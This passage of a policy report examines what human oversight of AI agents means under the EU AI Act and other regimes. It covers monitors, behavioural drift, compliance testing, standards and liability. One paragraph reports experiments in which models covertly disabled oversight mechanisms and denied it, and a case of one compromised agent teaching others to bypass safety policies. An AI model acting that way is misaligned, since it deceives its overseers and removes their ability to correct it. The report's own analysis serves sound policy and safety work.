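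The agenda has to bind the agent through training, through limits inside its decision process and through outside controls such as restricted access. Baum and colleagues also set three conditions for the technology. It must express the agenda as reasons that can have exceptions, not just as a closed list of rules. It must let people compare the agent's conduct over time with the agenda, and it must put revisions into effect reliably and soon. They think deployed agents don't currently meet these conditions in any demanding sense, and conclude that high-risk uses should wait until agents do.

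That conclusion would rule out even closely restricted agents if they can't weigh reasons. Limits on access and spending don't depend on the agent understanding anything. They provide a crude form of anticipatory oversight, which is enough to prevent a forbidden payment but not to notice that students are being neglected. The method also takes time. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that it will fail if the person has no support, and that agendas and inspection records can end up giving only the appearance of control.

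Gaube and colleagues take a broader approach in the framework they drew up after their seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. They define human oversight as something people deliberately undertake in order to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job to an acceptable level. One or more people must monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and the measure of success is whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. They divide the work into at least three layers:

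- Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs. A recruiter withdraws a rejection before it goes out.
- Systemic oversight looks for problems over days or weeks. A developer notices that the agent has begun to mark down people with career breaks, and changes it.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer finds that rejected applicants aren't getting the information they are entitled to, and requires a correction.

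The layers can pass problems to one another, so the recruiter can report a strange pattern even if she can't correct it. This division is useful for agents because the systemic layer can find cumulative harm that individual checks miss, although it can't recall the emails sent before anyone saw the pattern.

### Does this satisfy "during the period in which they are in use"?

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with this requirement. They treat each use of an agent as a cycle of setting the agenda, letting the agent act and inspecting the result. They also match their conditions to the abilities listed in Article 14. For example, comparing the agent's conduct with the agenda corresponds to monitoring for unexpected performance.

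The article's wording gives them some support. If an agent is in use for two years, a person who reviews its work every Friday and changes its limits is overseeing it during that period. The article doesn't require her to watch every action. Nannini and colleagues also read the article as leaving the timing of oversight to the provider's risk assessment, apart from the special rule on biometric identification.

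Setting limits before launch and then leaving the agent alone would not be enough, because overseers must be able to override its output and interrupt its operation. A later review can't interrupt an action the agent has already completed. Nannini and colleagues consider later review insufficient where irreversible actions would leave an unacceptable risk. They leave open whether Article 14 can accommodate oversight through later audits or whether legislators would have to amend it.

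Anticipatory oversight therefore probably satisfies the article only when combined, as Baum and colleagues intend, with a working stop and people who are available when the agent reaches one of its hand-back conditions. The Dagstuhl framework satisfies the wording more easily because it includes a real-time layer, but a company can't rely on that layer for a group of agents it can't feasibly oversee in real time. With only the other two layers, the company would be supervising the system during use but couldn't interrupt it.

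### Is oversight by other AI systems still human?

AI monitors can greatly reduce how much people have to read. Suppose one checks the recruitment agent's 20,000 daily actions, of which 20 are harmful. If it detects 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, a person receives 19 real warnings and about 400 false ones. Checking them at 30 seconds each takes her three and a half hours a day, compared with 167 hours for reviewing every action. This makes human involvement practical, but more than 95 per cent of the warnings she reads are false, and the monitor misses one harmful action.

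There is a good argument that this is still human oversight. People have long supervised machines through instruments, and a pilot who learns of an engine problem from a warning light is still flying the aircraft. Article 14 refers to interface tools, and the Dagstuhl definition allows for technological support. Without monitors, people would know less about what agents do.

The opposing argument is that an AI monitor, unlike a warning light that only reports a measurement, makes the judgement that the law expects from a person. If the monitor decides which actions are suspicious, summarises them and recommends an answer, the human may only be approving its recommendation. She is then overseeing the monitor, and it is arguably unclear who oversees the agent.

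Perez questions whether having a human involved is always desirable. Sometimes the safest design is a machine that stops itself and only then calls a person, and some aircraft systems can override the pilots. This is a strong argument about safety, especially for fast agents, but such a system doesn't count as human oversight on that basis, because Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system, however well its automatic protection works.

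A sensible test is whether people could discover that the monitor was wrong. They can if they set its criteria, regularly examine a random sample of the actions it didn't flag, and have the power to overrule it, but not if they see only the actions it flags. Letting the monitor pause an agent on its own leaves the decision to a person, provided that pausing is safe, but letting it approve a grave action takes that decision away.

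The evidence on how reliable AI monitors are is mixed. The 94.7 per cent detection rate that Perez cites is encouraging, but it comes from one study and doesn't show how a monitor would perform against an agent that was trying to avoid it. Perez also describes experiments in which models covertly disabled their oversight mechanisms and then denied it. In exercises where models tried to undermine human oversight, they succeeded partly because the people grew inattentive and trusting. Nannini and colleagues report a case in which one compromised agent taught others to bypass safety policies, so a monitor that exchanges messages with the agents it watches may be vulnerable too. AISI also found that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. These findings are a reason for companies to use AI monitors as an additional safeguard and not to rely on them for all their oversight.

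### Can an agent that drifts comply with the AI Act?

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements. An agent drifts when its behaviour gradually changes after release, for example because it accumulates memories or finds new ways to combine its tools. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider assesses whether it complies. If the system's behaviour later changes and nobody can detect or describe the change, the provider can't show that the assessment still applies. Nannini and colleagues argue that the system then fails the requirements on human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale.

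They accept some changes. An agent that chooses among documented tools, or uses information from earlier in a conversation, is behaving as the provider expected and tested. This is less clear for an agent whose underlying model keeps learning from its users, unless the provider planned for that learning in its assessment. The hardest case is an agent that develops behaviour nobody planned, with no identifiable moment of change.

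The argument is convincing as far as it goes, but it depends on drift being untraceable. A provider that can't tell what its system has become can't prove that the system is still compliant. The practical importance of this problem depends on how many agents are in this position, which the paper doesn't count. It cites research that measured several kinds of drift in groups of agents, so at least some drift can be traced in principle. The same research suggests that existing monitoring isn't designed to detect it.

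Providers can also do a lot to avoid the problem by fixing the version of the model, limiting or clearing the agent's memory, and keeping a closed list of tools. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals and comparing the agent's behaviour with the original assessment. Outside limits also help. For example, an agent without access to a bank account can't drift into making payments.

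Limits on access won't reveal every kind of drift. The recruitment agent might gradually give lower scores to people with career breaks while using the same tools. The provider could detect this by running the agent, with a copy of its current memory, on the same 500 test applications every month and comparing the scores. A provider that can do this can trace at least some of its agent's drift, so the conclusion applies less strongly. It applies best to agents with lasting memory, open-ended tools and no such test.

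The paper, published in April 2026, described the requirements as already binding, but the Omnibus has since postponed them for Annex III systems until December 2027. Until then, a provider doesn't breach these requirements by selling a drifting recruitment agent, although it would be unwise to design one that can't be made compliant.

### How could anyone test compliance?

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test compliance. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could tick every box without reducing any risk. With an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override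 the decisions they should.

Empirical tests produce much better evidence, but they need experts and time, and the results may not transfer from one workplace to another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. Some requirements, such as fairness, are difficult to test at all because people disagree about the right answer. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by using an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company could defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

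For agents, it would make more sense to choose the method of checking according to the requirement. A checklist is enough to establish whether a responsible person exists or whether the agent has access to payroll, but a stop function needs a trial. The firm with the delivery vans could run its agent in a test copy of its systems, interrupt it after every step and check the state of the insurance. This would show that stopping the agent after the first step left the vans uninsured, which a checklist would miss because it would record only that the stop button worked each time.

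Standards for such trials are still at an early stage. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that a draft international guide to human oversight was based on a system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer, and that nobody had published validated measures for overseeing several agents at once. A company that tests its oversight of agents today must therefore design its own test, and regulators have no agreed score to compare the result with.

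### Verdicts for each meaning

| Meaning | Instruments that use it | Achievable for agents? | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | AI Act for biometric matches only; the group Article 36's proposal for each attack | Rarely | The agent takes few actions, and a person can judge each one separately |
| Approval of plans or chosen high-stakes actions | Singapore's framework | Usually | A program outside the model enforces the approval, and the company has chosen the right actions |
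| Live monitoring with power to intervene | AI Act; South Korea's AI Basic Act; the American OMB memorandum | Only for some agents | The agent is slow enough for a person to respond, or pauses automatically when a monitor raises an alarm |
| A stop that leaves a safe state | AI Act; OECD Principles, which ask for safe override and decommissioning | Partly | Engineers have staged the outside actions or prepared compensations, and the stop doesn't need the agent's cooperation |
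| Understanding and correct interpretation | AI Act; California's test for human involvement | Partly | The agent has a fixed set of tools, and independent records show what it did |
| Final human determination | UNESCO's Recommendation; Canada's directive at Levels III and IV | Yes, if there is time to wait | The agent can't carry out the decision or change the facts that make it grave |
| Contestation afterwards | GDPR, Article 22; UNESCO's Recommendation; OECD Principles; the OMB memorandum | Yes, for reversible results | The affected person knows about the decision, and a reviewer has the records and the power to change it |
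| An identifiable responsible person | UNESCO's Recommendation; South Korea's enforcement decree; Singapore's framework; China's 2021 norms | Yes on paper, less often in substance | The person has real means to prevent harm, and the companies in a chain have agreed who answers for what |
| Limits set before the agent runs | Singapore's framework; US Directive 3000.09 | Yes for access and spending, not yet for values and judgement | Outside controls enforce the limits, and someone reviews and revises them |

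## What follows from the divergence for companies, regulators and affected people?

A company that sells a recruitment agent in several countries can build one version that meets every country's rules, sell a different version in each market, or stay out of some markets. Large technology companies have responded to European privacy law in all three ways. In May 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights in the GDPR to its consumer customers worldwide. A month earlier, Facebook had confirmed plans to move about 1.5 billion non-European users from its Irish company's terms of service to its American company's, which would keep them outside the GDPR. In July 2024, Facebook's parent company, Meta, said it would not release its next multimodal AI models in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable.

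### What each choice costs a company

A company that used a single version of its system in every country would have only one design to maintain and test. But that design would have to combine approval, monitoring, a stop function and appeals, because no country's rule covers everything the others require.

Most of the cost is staff time. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that users of high-risk systems would spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. At €40 an hour, €8,000 pays for 200 hours. The agent described earlier sends 2,000 emails a day. If recruiters spent 30 seconds approving each one, they would use up the 200 hours in 12 working days, and a full year would cost about €167,000. The Commission's estimate isn't necessarily wrong, because the Act requires someone to supervise such an agent, not to approve each email. But the comparison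 shows how much more an employer may pay for a human in the loop than for one on the loop.

Separate versions let the company's customers pay for approval only where the law requires it. But markets are hard to keep apart, because the AI Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. A company in Singapore that uses the agent to choose staff for its Paris office therefore needs the European version. One wrong setting could also let the agent send hundreds of unapproved rejections before anyone noticed.

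A company that withholds the product avoids these costs and the risk of a fine, but it also loses the sales. Fines for breaching the AI Act's oversight duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A cheaper alternative is to sell a general-purpose agent in Europe but exclude its use in recruitment, provided the company does so consistently in both its terms and its advertising. Some companies may wait, since the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only bought time. If she is right, more companies will stay out when the rules begin to apply.

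For most companies, it probably makes sense to build the controls once and staff them separately in each market. An approval step, a stop function and a queue for appeals are mostly software, which the provider writes once, but an employer pays reviewers for every job application. The provider could leave the approval step on by default, so that a mistake in the settings would delay emails rather than send them without approval.

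### What a certificate of oversight proves

A customer may still want proof that a product has human oversight, and existing certificates provide less of it than a customer might expect from their names. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025), a draft from Europe's two main standards organisations, would adopt an international standard for AI management systems that applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI. An auditor who certifies a company under this standard examines how it manages AI, including its policies and who is responsible for what. A company could have excellent procedures, properly consider adding an approval step to an agent, decide against it, and sell the agent without one.

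EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, covers the quality management system that the Act requires of providers. The European Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited the standard in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the rules on quality management, but not with Article 14.

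Under the AI Act, providers of recruitment agents and most other Annex III systems assess their own products and sign a declaration of conformity, and no outside body has to examine the product. The declaration covers the product as sold, so it can't show whether a customer's overseers have enough time or whether anybody makes the final decision. A customer would learn more by asking the vendor what happens to a rejection if no human does anything.

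### The moral crumple zone

The people whom companies appoint as overseers can be blamed for a system's failures even if they had little control over what it did. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

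One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it had closed because of a control room light that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts still focused on the operators' errors. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over a plane they rarely flew by hand at that altitude. Bainbridge had described this kind of handover in 1983, and Elish adds an account of who gets blamed when it fails.

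The clearest recent example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber had not enabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. It relied on the safety driver to intervene, but had not designed the system to alert the driver. Uber had also reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

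Vasquez was partly to blame, since the investigators found she had been looking at her phone. But they also listed Uber's failure to deal with automation complacency among the causes, and only the company could have done anything about that.

Vague definitions make this outcome more likely. Suppose a company must provide "appropriate" oversight and assigns one recruiter to approve 900 rejections a day. If a rejected applicant proves discrimination, the company can produce a log with the recruiter's name beside the decision. A requirement for "appropriate" oversight does not oblige it to record that the recruiter had 30 seconds to decide. A rule that specified the recruiter's powers and working conditions would make it easier to show that the company had given her too little time or power to do the job.

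Overseers may also have reasons not to intervene. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that AI systems penalise the person the law expects to override them. She also describes senior staff who lost their jobs to AI and returned as contractors to supervise it. If a contractor slows the system down, the company may not renew her contract. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how common this is.

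#### Who is legally liable?

Courts don't always excuse the company. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned 67 per cent of the blame for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla was ordered to pay about 243 million dollars, made up of its share of the compensation plus punitive damages. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue Workday, which makes screening software, on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers who used it.

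The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers overseers some indirect protection. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer remains liable to the injured person for the full amount. Suppose a defective AI system recommends ten times the correct dose and a nurse approves it. The manufacturer can't reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the nurse, though it may try to recover some of the money from the hospital.

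The manufacturer can still argue that the product wasn't defective, because its instructions told the nurse to check every dose. A badly designed oversight measure can therefore become part of the defence. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't help a rejected job applicant. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. The applicant has to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or national negligence rules.

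The AI Act's fines apply to providers and deployers, not to the employee a deployer assigns as overseer. EU whistleblower rules protect an employee who reports a breach of the Act. They don't clearly protect a recruiter whose manager thinks she overrides the agent too often, though that conflict is probably more common.

### What the affected person gets

If the same agent refuses a woman's application without any human involvement, her options depend on where she lives and what kind of organisation uses the agent.

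| Who uses the agent | Must a person decide first? | What can she demand afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| A German bank that relies on the contract exception | No | A human reviewer, a chance to give her view and to contest the result |
| A company in Quebec | No | The reasons, and a chance to put her case to an employee who can review the decision |
| A Canadian federal department, at Level III | Yes | An explanation, and whatever appeal existing law provides |
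| An American bank | No | The specific reasons for refusing credit, but no reviewer |
| A Californian employer, from January 2027 | No | An appeal to a person, unless the business let her opt out beforehand |
| An employer in an American state without such a rule | No | Nothing, unless she has a claim under another law such as discrimination law |
| A company in China | Only if she exercises her right to refuse a solely automated decision | An explanation |
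| A company in Singapore | No | No specific right to a human review |

The differences in protection don't depend on how serious the decision is. Quebec's privacy law gives a borrower who is refused a loan the right to a reviewer, but she might lose that right by moving to Ontario. In the United States, credit law has long required lenders to explain refusals, while employers can usually reject applicants without giving a reason. California's rules on automated decisions list lending as a significant decision, but the underlying privacy act exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, so the rules won't cover many bank customers.

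A company could offer the same appeal everywhere. If the recruitment agent rejects 1,900 people a day, 1 per cent of them appeal and each appeal takes 20 minutes, reviewers would need a little over six hours a day. The workload is this small only because hardly anyone appeals. If people appealed at the 11.7 per cent rate of Medicare Advantage patients, the company would need about 74 hours a day, or more than nine full-time reviewers.

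Even where a person reviews the decision, the applicant may have no contact with her. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from an American non-profit, imagines a housing clerk who has 40 minutes to check an AI system's ranking of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds for each name. She can move anyone up or down, but she can't see what the ranking left out, and the applicants have no way to tell her. A regulation could therefore protect the clerk's power to change the ranking without helping the applicants.

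### The state of the standards

Regulators hope that technical standards will make the general wording of oversight laws more precise, but work on standards for the AI Act has been slow. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then, the only harmonised standard was the one on quality management.

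The draft standard prEN 18229-1 originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency, and the Serbian standards institute, ISS, still lists it with that scope. In February 2026, the German engineering association VDE wrote in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) that it expected this draft to turn Article 14 into engineering and governance measures. The committee has since split the draft. By May, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) had the subtitle "Part 1: Logging", and human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3.

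The German standards institute published the oversight draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), divides oversight measures into three categories:

- retrospective review, in which people examine what the system has already done;
- alert-triggered intervention, in which they respond to a warning;
- continuous monitoring.

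None of these categories is approval before each result takes effect. The closest clause, on remote biometric identification, has a heading about preventing "unreviewed identification outputs". This follows Article 14, which requires approval only for that use. Other headings cover reaction times, overload, tests for automation bias and the transition to a safe state.

One heading in the draft standard is "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", which could matter a great deal for AI agents. If the final standard lets providers of very fast agents rely on later review, that would largely settle whether Article 14 permits this, which Nannini and colleagues left open. They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The report predates this draft, so the new clause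 may address part of the criticism.

The draft may become a standard quickly. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote if national members respond positively to a draft. The committee then addresses their comments in the next version. Nannini and colleagues report that the procedure covers six of the most delayed drafts. If it also covers the oversight draft, a regulator who thinks the draft allows later review too readily may have to wait for a second edition to get that changed.

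#### International standards and mappings

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing their own guide, ISO/IEC 42105. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) uses "human oversight" to mean "human control and monitoring of AI systems" and applies to all types of organisations. National bodies collected comments until February 2026. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed this guide and the European draft as under development.

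A company that follows the international guide gets useful advice but is not presumed to comply with the AI Act. The European and international standards may also differ on purpose. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2024) reported that the European committee had declined to develop two key AI Act standards jointly with ISO and IEC. Joint work would have been easier for companies that sell worldwide, but would have left Europe less free to write standards around its own law.

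Standards can also be used where the law that gives them force doesn't apply. In July, the British standards institution (BSI) issued the same oversight draft under the title *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A British company can follow it at home, but under British law doing so creates no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

Several organisations publish mappings, often called crosswalks, that match the provisions of one framework with those of another. NIST, for example, has published one between its risk framework and Singapore's AI Verify testing framework. The European oversight draft has an annex that relates its clauses to the AI Act, and CEN and CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* will explain how the European standards fit together. These documents spare compliance officers a lot of searching, but they can also mislead them,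 because a table may put two clauses in the same row even though one requires a reviewer to approve a decision and the other requires a supervisor to be able to stop the system. A crosswalk for oversight would be more useful with a column for what happens when the human does nothing.

### Can a standard settle a disagreement about purpose?

A standard can settle technical questions, such as how quickly a stop function must work or how a provider should test for automation bias. It is much less suited to deciding whether an employer may let software reject job applicants at all. Engineers can measure how many errors a recruiter catches, but they cannot measure whether an applicant deserves a human decision even when the software is more accurate.

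The ETUC made a related argument at a seminar in January 2026, where its slides presented negotiation between employers and workers as a limit to standardisation (CEN and CENELEC, 2026). For example, the number of files a recruiter must review in an hour affects how many errors she catches, so a standards committee has a reason to discuss it. But it is also a working condition that she and her colleagues might want their union to negotiate. The ETUC also noted that it doesn't have 34 experts, one for each national member, to influence the votes.

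The European Ombudsman points out that the Commission must verify that a standard satisfies the legal requirements before citing it in the Official Journal. A standards committee therefore can't formally replace Article 14's purpose with its own. In practice, though, most providers will follow a cited standard because it is the safest way to show compliance. If the standard allows a weekly review of an agent's work, few providers will pay for someone to watch the agent all day.

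It therefore matters who writes the standards and who can read them. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. The CJEU ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. Yet an applicant who wanted to know what oversight to expect would have to pay DIN at least €105.20 to read the committee's draft on oversight.

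### One definition, one vocabulary or deliberate variety?

Some people would prefer a single international definition. The Michigan Journal of International Law piece mentioned earlier proposed a treaty modelled on Article 14, which would let a company show compliance once and give people in different countries similar protection. Political leaders have also shown some interest in common rules. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*; El Khyat, 2026, *World leaders want AI to remain under human control*). In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Brussels was considering a global AI deal.

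But an international body that tests powerful models would not give a rejected job applicant a person to review the decision. Recent negotiations also suggest that a common definition would be weak. Drafters of the Council of Europe's treaty dropped the right to human review, and negotiators in the weapons talks agreed on a text only after removing "human control". A government that already requires a human decision would have little reason to accept a definition that requires only a stop button, and a government that prefers automation would resist a definition that requires a human decision.

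Others defend variety in the rules because Article 14 itself requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context, and because countries can learn from each other's mistakes only if they try different rules. This is a good argument for adapting oversight to the system, but it doesn't justify the difference between Quebec and Ontario, where the software and the refusal can be the same.

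A shared vocabulary with different duties seems more achievable. Countries would agree on separate terms for approval before a decision, power to stop a system and review on request, and each country would decide when to require each kind of oversight. One starting point could be Baum and Laux's distinction between a person who is part of a process and one who supervises it from outside. The ISO/IEC guide could be another if it kept these functions apart. Companies would still face different duties, but buyers would know which kind of oversight a product provides.

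Governments sometimes choose ambiguous words because they disagree. "Meaningful human control" attracted wide support partly because states could interpret it differently. Precise terms would have exposed the disagreement sooner, which would have been inconvenient for diplomats but useful to companies that have to build AI systems and applicants who want to know whether anyone read their files.

The Commission's advisers have asked for stronger oversight without settling this question. On 16 November 2026, its chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisory group issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough and that the EU should not weaken its existing legislation. They say lower-risk uses of AI could advance faster, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard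 to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. DG Humana notes that they also call for "meaningful human oversight".

The AI Act attaches its oversight duties to high-risk purposes, so an office agent with access to a company's bank account and files can fall outside them. Under the advisers' criteria, the agent's autonomy or the difficulty of reversing its actions would be enough to justify stronger oversight. This approach is closer to Singapore's checkpoints and UNESCO's rule on irreversible decisions. However, the statement's abstract doesn't specify whether a person should approve such actions, watch them or review them later, so a legislator who adopted its wording would still have to choose.

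The advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them. For human oversight, this would mean testing the overseers too, for example by planting errors to see if they catch them.
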